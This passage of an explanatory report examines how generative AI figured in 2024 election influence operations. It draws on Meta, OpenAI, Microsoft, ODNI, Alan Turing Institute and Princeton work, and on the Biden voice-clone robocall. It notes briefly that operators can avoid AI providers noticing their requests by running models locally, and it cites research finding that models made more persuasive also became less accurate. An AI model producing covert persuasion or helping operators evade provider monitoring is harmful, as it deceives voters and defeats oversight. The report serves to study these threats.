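The evidence for this is one-sided, however, because a network that AI had helped stay hidden would not be in the report. Meta gave no estimate of how many networks it misses or how long the ones it caught had been running, and both numbers could rise even as it kept finding networks that use AI. Meta warned that the period in which defenders have an advantage is "real, but likely not indefinite".

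Meta also found some networks with help from other companies. Information from OpenAI led it to the Ghana-based network and the Burke Institute, and a tip from another company prompted the Pakistani investigation. Using AI can create a new risk for operators, because a company that runs the model may notice what they ask it to produce. They can avoid that risk by running a model on their own computers.

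Meta also discovered some networks late. In early 2025, after a tip from Google, it removed an Iranian network aimed at Azeri speakers in Azerbaijan and Turkey. The network had about 44,000 Page followers and 63,000 Instagram followers. Its operators had posted about the Paris Olympics and Israel's September 2024 pager attacks, so they had probably been active for months before Meta acted. Meta linked the network to STORM-2035, an Iranian operation that OpenAI and Microsoft had exposed in August 2024. Although the network was not aimed at American voters, its late discovery means that Clegg's December 2024 review was based on an incomplete list of networks.

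It is harder to judge whether AI has helped networks win an audience. In 2024, Meta usually said it had removed a network before it could build a real following. It did not say this in any of the nine individual case studies of August 2026. One of them describes 35 Iranian accounts that posed as American activists, students and designers and posted some AI-generated content. About 79,400 accounts followed the ones on Instagram, but Meta did not report how many of these followers were real Americans.

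In that report, the networks with the most elaborate AI did not always have the most followers. The Burke Institute's Pages and Instagram accounts had about 200 followers each, despite its AI-generated experts and $6,400 in ads. The network based in France and Spain, for which Meta mentioned no specific use of AI, had 184,200 Page followers after spending $21,400. This is consistent with Meta's view that making content is not the main obstacle, but the comparison is rough because the networks had different budgets and targeted different countries.

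## What AI companies, governments and researchers found

Meta can watch an operation only once it reaches Meta's apps. An AI company may see the same operators earlier, when they ask its model for text, and intelligence agencies and academics can follow them onto services Meta does not run.

### OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI looks for misuse of its own models and bans the accounts responsible. *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), published in May, describes five operations from the previous three months, including Doppelganger, Spamouflage and one run by the Israeli firm STOIC. Operators used the models to write comments and articles, translate, invent names and biographies, and fix code. OpenAI found that they produced more text, with fewer language errors, than they could have without the models, which supports Meta's warnings about volume and language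 skills. The operators still made mistakes, such as publishing the model's refusal messages.

None of the five operations scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. A score of 2 means an operation is active on several platforms but hasn't spread into real communities.

By October 2024, OpenAI had disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks that year, including some run by hackers. Four had posted about elections, according to OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), and only one, in Rwanda, dealt exclusively with an election. An Iranian operation had generated articles and comments about the US race. OpenAI placed all four at level 2, and most of the posts it found had few or no likes, shares or comments.

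This verdict is not fully independent of Meta's. Nimmo devised the Breakout Scale in 2020. In 2024 he moved from Meta to OpenAI, where he worked on these reports. OpenAI also can't see what operators do with other companies' models or with models they run themselves.

OpenAI most often saw operators use its models after they had acquired email addresses and social media accounts but before they posted anything. That fits Meta's case for behavioral detection, because the fake accounts already exist before operators use AI. A2Z, an operation that mainly concerned Azerbaijan and its neighbours but also commented on European elections, fits Meta's other argument less well. After OpenAI cut off the operation's access, its known accounts stopped posting for the duration of the election periods in the EU, Britain and France. The operators may have feared exposure, but they may also have depended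 on AI to write the comments.

A false story about AI manipulation attracted more attention than any other deceptive activity in the October report, including the real examples of AI manipulation. This is close to what Meta had warned about as "perception hacking".

Microsoft's *Same targets, new playbooks* covers Taiwan's election of 13 January 2024, where Microsoft first saw a state-backed group use AI content to try to influence a foreign election. On election day, Spamouflage posted recordings in which Terry Gou, the owner of Foxconn, seemed to endorse a presidential candidate. Gou had left the race in November and endorsed nobody, and Microsoft thought the voice was probably AI-generated. A fake letter with the same endorsement had circulated days earlier, and Taiwanese fact-checkers had already debunked it.

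Meta had worried about fakes like this at critical moments, but this one didn't work well because YouTube acted before many people had heard the recordings. Spamouflage also used AI to make memes accusing another candidate, William Lai, of embezzlement, but wrote them in the simplified characters used in mainland China, not Taiwan.

Microsoft gave examples but no count, and did not measure any effect on voters. The Atlantic Council (2024) reported that by August 2024 Microsoft thought many operators had gone back to simple edits, miscaptioned material and fake logos.

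### American intelligence before the November vote

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, published regular updates before the 2024 election. Its *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024) describes Russia as the largest producer of AI content about the election, in text, images, audio and video. Iranian operators used AI to write posts and fake news articles in English and Spanish. Chinese operators used AI-generated newsreaders and profile pictures to worsen disputes over drugs, immigration and abortion, but ODNI did not think they were trying to affect the election result.

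ODNI concluded that AI was speeding up parts of these operations but was "not yet a revolutionary influence tool", as an official put it, Michigan Public reported. ODNI thought the risk depended on whether foreign operators could get around the restrictions in AI tools without being caught, build sophisticated models of their own, and target and distribute what they made. The last factor is similar to Meta's point about winning an audience.

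Some of the best-known Russian fakes may have needed little or no AI. ODNI thought Russian operators had staged a video in which a woman falsely accused Kamala Harris of a hit-and-run. In October, ODNI's *Election Security Update* (2024) attributed to Russia fabricated claims about the earlier career of Tim Walz, the Democratic vice-presidential candidate, and mentioned signs of manipulation without specifying AI. But DFRLab's *What to expect from foreign threat actors following the 2024 US election* (2024) describes one of the Walz videos, in which a man posing as a former student falsely accused him of abuse, as AI-generated. The real former student told the Associated Press that it was an impersonation.

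Millions of people viewed that content, so engagement was not always low in 2024. But it is hard to estimate how common such successes were from the intelligence updates, because ODNI did not publish totals or most of its evidence.

### Counting the fakes

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, counted cases from public sources. In May 2024 they reported AI interference in 19 of the 112 national elections held since January 2023, according to TechInformed. IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024) reports that they then monitored that summer's elections in Europe and confirmed 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the UK and 11 in the EU and French elections combined.

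*How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024), a review of the institute's report by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, quotes the report's finding of "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate – volumes" in the US election. The researchers also tracked how three prominent deepfakes spread. The ten most influential accounts sharing a fake video of Harris, originally a parody, all belonged to prominent right-leaning Americans and showed no sign of being bots. The video's spread peaked after Elon Musk reposted it.

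Another video made a Secret Service agent appear to smirk during the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Three of the ten accounts that spread it most belonged to news organisations and one to fact-checkers. These four accounts had correctly reported it as fake, but their reports gave it more exposure, which complicates Meta's reliance on fact-checkers.

The Alan Turing Institute found no conclusive evidence that AI disinformation had meaningfully affected any result in 2024. Stockwell gave two main reasons in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*: there was little of it compared with false statements by politicians and influencers, and the people who consumed it often already agreed with it. However, counting viral cases can't rule out smaller effects, and it misses content shared privately. Stockwell, the lead author, said researchers urgently needed better access to platforms'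 data, according to UKTN's *AI content amplified harmful narratives in year of elections, report claims* (2024).

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan classified all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in 2024 elections. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. Some of those were parodies, and others were open uses of AI, such as a candidate with laryngitis who typed messages for a clone of his own voice to read. The other 39 included four financial scams.

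For each deceptive case, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making something similar without AI, for instance by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. They also cited a News Literacy Project count in which "cheap fakes", made by ordinary editing or mislabelling, were seven times as common as AI content in the US election.

The cost estimates are a strong argument that AI was unnecessary for any one of these fakes. They are weaker evidence about fakes made in bulk, because at a few hundred dollars each, a thousand would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The database is also small and depends on what journalists noticed. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that it might be missing many entries, though a similar list by the German Marshall Fund, starting from September 2023, had only 133.

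*Generative Propaganda* (2025) reports that influencers, political consultants and other creators often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote someone, because using it covertly to attack people carried legal and reputational risks. The paper disputes the idea that deepfakes are limited mainly by cost, quality and distribution. If that is right, deceptive fakes were scarce in 2024 partly because campaigners feared those risks, and they could become more common if the risks fell.

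### The Biden robocall

The best-documented deepfake of 2024 was a phone call that involved no foreign government or social network. On Sunday 21 January, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic primary, thousands of voters heard what sounded like President Biden's voice telling them to "save your vote for the November election", falsely implying that they couldn't vote in both. The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the FCC, the US communications regulator, describes how a political consultant, Steve Kramer, arranged the call.

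Kramer wrote the script and included "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's. At 8:57 on the Saturday morning he emailed it to an acquaintance, a street magician who knew how to use AI tools. The magician used software from ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company, and sent back two versions by 10:13. Kramer's father paid the magician $150. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, the magician later said the audio took only 20 minutes and $1 to make.

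Kramer then gave a calling company a list of likely Democratic voters and a phone number to display as the caller ID. The number belonged to Kathy Sullivan (named in Fortune, 2024), a former chair of the state party who was helping to run a campaign to write in Biden's name on the ballot. Kramer had found it in public election filings and wanted a local number because people would be more likely to answer. The company had placed 9,581 calls by 7:12 on Sunday evening, about an hour after the calls began.

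Confused voters began phoning Sullivan at about 6:17. She reported the matter to the state attorney general's office on Monday morning, when the press was already covering it. Investigators traced the robocalls through the phone companies to Kramer. He stayed silent until the magician went public in late February, then admitted responsibility and claimed he had wanted to prompt AI regulation.

The FCC concluded that Kramer had meant to defraud voters and fined him $6 million. It charged $1,000 for each of 3,000 calls it had verified, then doubled the total because the offence was serious. Ramer (2025), in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, reported that a jury acquitted him of state charges of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. In a separate federal lawsuit, which Kramer never answered, a judge ruled against him by default and barred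 him from making similar calls nationwide, according to the League of Women Voters.

Neither the FCC's order nor the court cases give an estimate of how many people stayed at home because of the call, and Biden's easy win in the primary doesn't show how many did.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a voice impersonator could have made the recording almost as easily, and at these prices AI saved Kramer little money, though it gave him a usable recording in 76 minutes. Investigators identified Kramer from call records and emails, which supports Meta's belief that operators leave traces apart from their content. But they identified him after the calls had gone out, whereas Meta hopes to remove networks before they reach people.

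The case is harder to reconcile with Meta's argument about audiences. Kramer could reach thousands of real voters at once without followers or engagement, because he had a voter list and paid a company to call the numbers on it. Meta's argument is reassuring about covert networks that must attract attention on social media, but much less so about phone calls, text messages or anything else that people can send directly to voters.

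### What happened to the November networks elsewhere

When Meta exposed the three countries' operations in November 2023, it also named 90 related accounts on X: 85 from China, three from Iran and two from Russia. Researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found that X had removed only four by mid-February 2024. X suspended another 81 about 12 days after *The Washington Post* reported that the accounts were still there, and five remained on 25 April, including all three from Iran, according to the Stanford Freeman Spogli Institute.

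The researchers found 21 more accounts that seemed to belong to the Chinese network, ten of them still active. They posted mostly about the US election, Trump and Biden. This supports Meta's view that taking down a network on one platform may leave it running on others. The findings also support the view that copying does not attract an audience, since twelve of the 85 Chinese accounts had posted almost the same message about Biden and tariffs, and all 85 together had only 5,739 followers.

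The Russian brands had larger followings on other platforms than on Facebook, where their Page had about 1,000 followers. By May 2024, Military Wave had 31,230 subscribers on Telegram and a successor to People Say had 13,200 followers on TikTok. The TikTok account's most popular video had 7.9 million views, but it showed a safari, and most of the account's posts had a few hundred views. The Stanford team did not establish how many of these followers were real or whether any of them changed their minds.

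### Whether better content wins an audience

Testing Meta's claim that content was not the operators' main difficulty requires separating content from distribution. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *PNAS Nexus*, came closer to doing this than most studies. They studied DCWeekly, a Russian-linked propaganda site, before and after it began using AI in 2023. It published more articles on a wider range of subjects afterwards. In a survey experiment using articles from both periods, the later ones were still persuasive.

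AI helped a real operation produce more articles without making them less convincing. That is a larger benefit than one would expect from Meta's argument, at least for a site with few writers. But the comparison cannot prove that AI caused every change. The study also does not show that AI brought the site more readers, because researchers gave participants the articles to read.

Experiments with chatbots have the same limitation. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that conversations with AI models could change people's political views. Training and instructing a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness more than tailoring its arguments to each person did, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin,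 Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) found that such conversations could shift support for candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland.

These results weaken any claim that content hardly matters. A model can argue with each person individually, which a fake account pasting politicians' posts cannot do. However, the participants had agreed to talk to the chatbot, while a covert operator must first get strangers' attention. Meta's claim about the main difficulty therefore still holds for 2024, but it would be much weaker if an operator could start and sustain conversations with many real users.

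### Were the fears exaggerated?

By the end of 2024, many researchers thought AI disinformation had mattered less than expected. In *AI-pocalypse Now*, a review for the Munich Security Conference, Carr and Köhler (2024) judged it "both less prevalent and less impactful than widely expected". Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, told PolitiFact that AI had not driven two of the biggest false stories of the campaign's last weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about federal hurricane relief. CREST's *Disinformation*, a research review, adds that very few Americans encounter foreign influence operations directly.

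The counterargument is that generative AI can do harm without changing any votes, so election results are the wrong measure. Stockwell reported that some British voters couldn't tell whether material was real, and that one candidate received online abuse after people wrongly accused him of being an AI invention because his photo looked edited. Others made deepfake pornography of female politicians, many of whom said it had distressed them. The Strategist's *AI disinformation* (2024) warns that such harassment could discourage people from standing for office.

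Private messaging is another gap. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, points out that the design of services such as WhatsApp and Telegram limits oversight. It also notes that the extent of foreign interference in the 2016 US election became clear only years later. These are good reasons not to treat the 2024 counts as final, but they aren't evidence of a large hidden campaign.

The sceptics have the better case on whether a flood of deepfakes decided elections, which is what most people had feared. The evidence on trust and harassment is mostly individual cases and early signs, so nobody can say with much confidence how large the damage was. Meta's forecast hardly addressed those harms because it was about covert networks trying to win an audience.

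### AI in domestic campaigns

Meta had also warned that people would disagree about how real parties and campaigns should use AI. In WIRED's database, Kapoor and Narayanan found 22 cases from the 2024 elections in which candidates or their supporters used AI for campaigning. They judged that in 19 of them the apparent aim was to improve campaign material rather than mislead voters, but accepted that reasonable people could disagree about whether such uses were legitimate. In Indonesia, for example, AI-made cartoon avatars made no false claims for fact-checkers to correct, but they softened the image of Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, who won the presidency.

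Other cases were harder to classify. Trump shared pictures suggesting that Taylor Swift and her fans supported him. Some were AI-generated, one post was labeled as satire, and two pictures showed a real supporter. Gilbert + Tobin list the case among fabricated celebrity endorsements, which seemed to come mainly from domestic users.

Behavioral detection does not help with such posts, because there are no fake accounts to find when a candidate shares them under his own name. The candidate also has the audience that covert networks struggle to attract.
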